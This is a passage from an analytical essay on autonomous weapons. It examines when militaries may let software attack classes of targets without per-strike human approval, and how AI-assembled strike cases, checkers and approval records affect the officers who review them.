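Autonomy at the front is now meant to protect drone pilots as well as to counter jamming. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief, and front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength. Most short-range pilots will probably continue to choose the target and let software finish the attack. Class approval is more likely to spread on supply routes, where links to drones are harder to maintain, and in areas that civilians have left.

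NATO's border zone would suit class approval if governments evacuated the farms and villages inside it. Keeping only soldiers out would leave the residents there. Better communication links would slow the spread of class approval everywhere, because an operator hundreds of kilometres away could approve each attack from safety. A few accidents in which drones hit their own side's trucks might also slow it.

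Thibeau uses the Taiwan Strait as his example of naval combat. He expects little civilian traffic there in a declared war zone and thinks telling warships apart would be nearly trivial. He also argues that enemy missiles move faster than any operator can react. That is a good reason to let a ship's guns fire at missiles automatically, but it doesn't support letting a weapon decide which ships to sink. A warship travelling at 30 knots covers about nine kilometres in ten minutes, so a person usually has time to look at it.

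Class approval at sea will depend on whether satellite links survive. Without them, a commander may have to choose between sending weapons to search for warships of a certain type and not attacking at all. Even then, "weapons free", which allows attacks on anything not positively identified as friendly, would be reckless near neutral shipping, because it could allow an attack on a neutral ferry. "Weapons tight", which allows attacks only on targets identified as hostile, would be safer if the software can recognise a warship from an unusual angle or in bad weather. If a navy sank a neutral ship by mistake, it might go back to approving each attack. This is the least certain of the forecasts, since no recent war between large navies has tested it.

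Air defence will almost certainly keep supervision for fast missiles. Slow drones leave time for approval, but American commanders have a new incentive not to hesitate. In November Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. His memo mainly covers permission to buy and field these systems, not individual shots. But if commanders take the same attitude to individual shots and keep no matching record of near misses with friendly or civilian aircraft, operators will learn that firing is safer for their careers. Large raids would add to this pressure, while shooting down one airliner could reverse it very quickly.

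### How the approver's work may change

AI agents could soon assemble the whole case for a strike, including the pictures, the intercepts, the legal justification and a choice of weapons. Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, told Defense One (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026) that he had watched such systems do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. An officer could use the time saved to look for civilians. But an error at any step can make the case wrong, and the document the officer sees looks equally tidy either way. If a case takes ten steps, each is right 98 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the whole case is right only about 82 per cent of the time.

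Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argues on more theoretical grounds that a language model will inevitably make things up when a task needs more computation than the model can do for each token, the unit of text it processes. Designers can partly get around this limit by letting the model work for longer or pass calculations to ordinary software. Managing the agents may be harder. A Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work directly on Agent Network told Defense One that governing all of the department's agents will be nearly impossible.

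A second system could check the first one's work. Under the April doctrine, AI is expected to compare data from several platforms to confirm what they show. However, both systems may rely on the same bad file, and the checker may raise too many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and the checker flags 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones, 98 of its 114 flags will be false alarms. After a few nights, the officer may start dismissing flags without looking. The War on the Rocks contributor, who favours such checks, concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

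Approving targets in batches would show the officer the total harm expected from a night's attacks, which she can't see when she reviews them one by one. But the total could hide the target that puts civilians at most risk. If staff expect 12 civilian deaths from a batch of 40 attacks, the risk may be spread over many streets or come entirely from one house. She would need to see the targets with the highest expected civilian harm separately and be able to remove one without rejecting the other 39.

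American rules already send strikes with a high collateral damage estimate to more senior people. An article in The Cove proposes that Australian units require a second approver for some AI-recommended strikes, with the estimate as one possible trigger. Using the estimate this way adds scrutiny to the strikes that staff expect to do the most harm, but it fails if they misidentify the target. A school listed in the files as a naval store may get a low estimate, which would leave the decision with a junior officer. The article's proposal partly covers such errors, because a recommendation from an ally's system could also trigger the second review. Staff who are afraid of losing a target would still have a reason to keep the estimate just below the threshold.

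Automatic records would let a command tell which of its strikes used AI, something Central Command could not do after the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq. Under a proposal in The Cove, the operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identifier and any warning about the source of the data. The commander would acknowledge each item before approving the strike, and the unit would review the record afterwards. Investigators could then check whether mistakes became more common after a supplier updated the model.

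The same author proposes five questions for the legal officer to ask, including whether evidence independent of the AI shows a lawful target and what the officer would ask with ten more seconds. In the author's scenario, the officer has thirty seconds to advise, or six seconds per question. Officers might learn to recite the answers, and the records would look perfect even if nobody had thought about the questions.

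### A tank in a field and a van in a town

In a hypothetical example, an army uses the same recognition software in two places. The software detects 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly marks 1 per cent of civilian ones as military.

| | Open country | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 50 tanks | 5 trucks |
| Civilian vehicles present | 20 | 2,000 |
| Military vehicles marked, on average | 45 | 4.5 |
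| Civilian vehicles marked, on average | 0.2 | 20 |
| Share of marks that are wrong | 0.4% | 82% |

The software is equally accurate in both places, but most of its marks in the town are wrong because the town has many more civilian vehicles to misidentify. A real system would probably do even worse there, since a delivery van looks more like a military truck than a tractor looks like a tank.

If a reviewer rejects 90 per cent of the wrong marks and 10 per cent of the right ones, in open country she lets four or five tanks escape per operation and saves a civilian vehicle about once every six operations. In the town, she prevents 18 wrong strikes per operation and blocks a strike on a real truck about every other time. Her approval is clearly worth having in the town, but about a third of the strikes she approves there are still wrong. The army would also need a second source for each vehicle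 and someone to count the people near it.

A commander might therefore approve attacks on any tank inside a marked stretch of open country for the next hour, but insist on approving each vehicle in the town separately. The looser rule still has risks. A farm vehicle mistaken for a tank may be carrying a family away from the fighting, and a tank's crew may be trying to surrender. Ramos would probably object to the looser rule, since he thinks autonomy may work in the sky and on the open ocean, but not on the ground.

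The two rules also meet at the edge of the town. If a tank drives in among the houses, the weapon following it has to break off or request approval, and jamming may block the request. An army that wants to use one weapon under both rules must buy one that can attack without approval. In the town, only a software setting and an order would make that weapon wait for a person's approval, and a commander losing the battle might change both in an afternoon.
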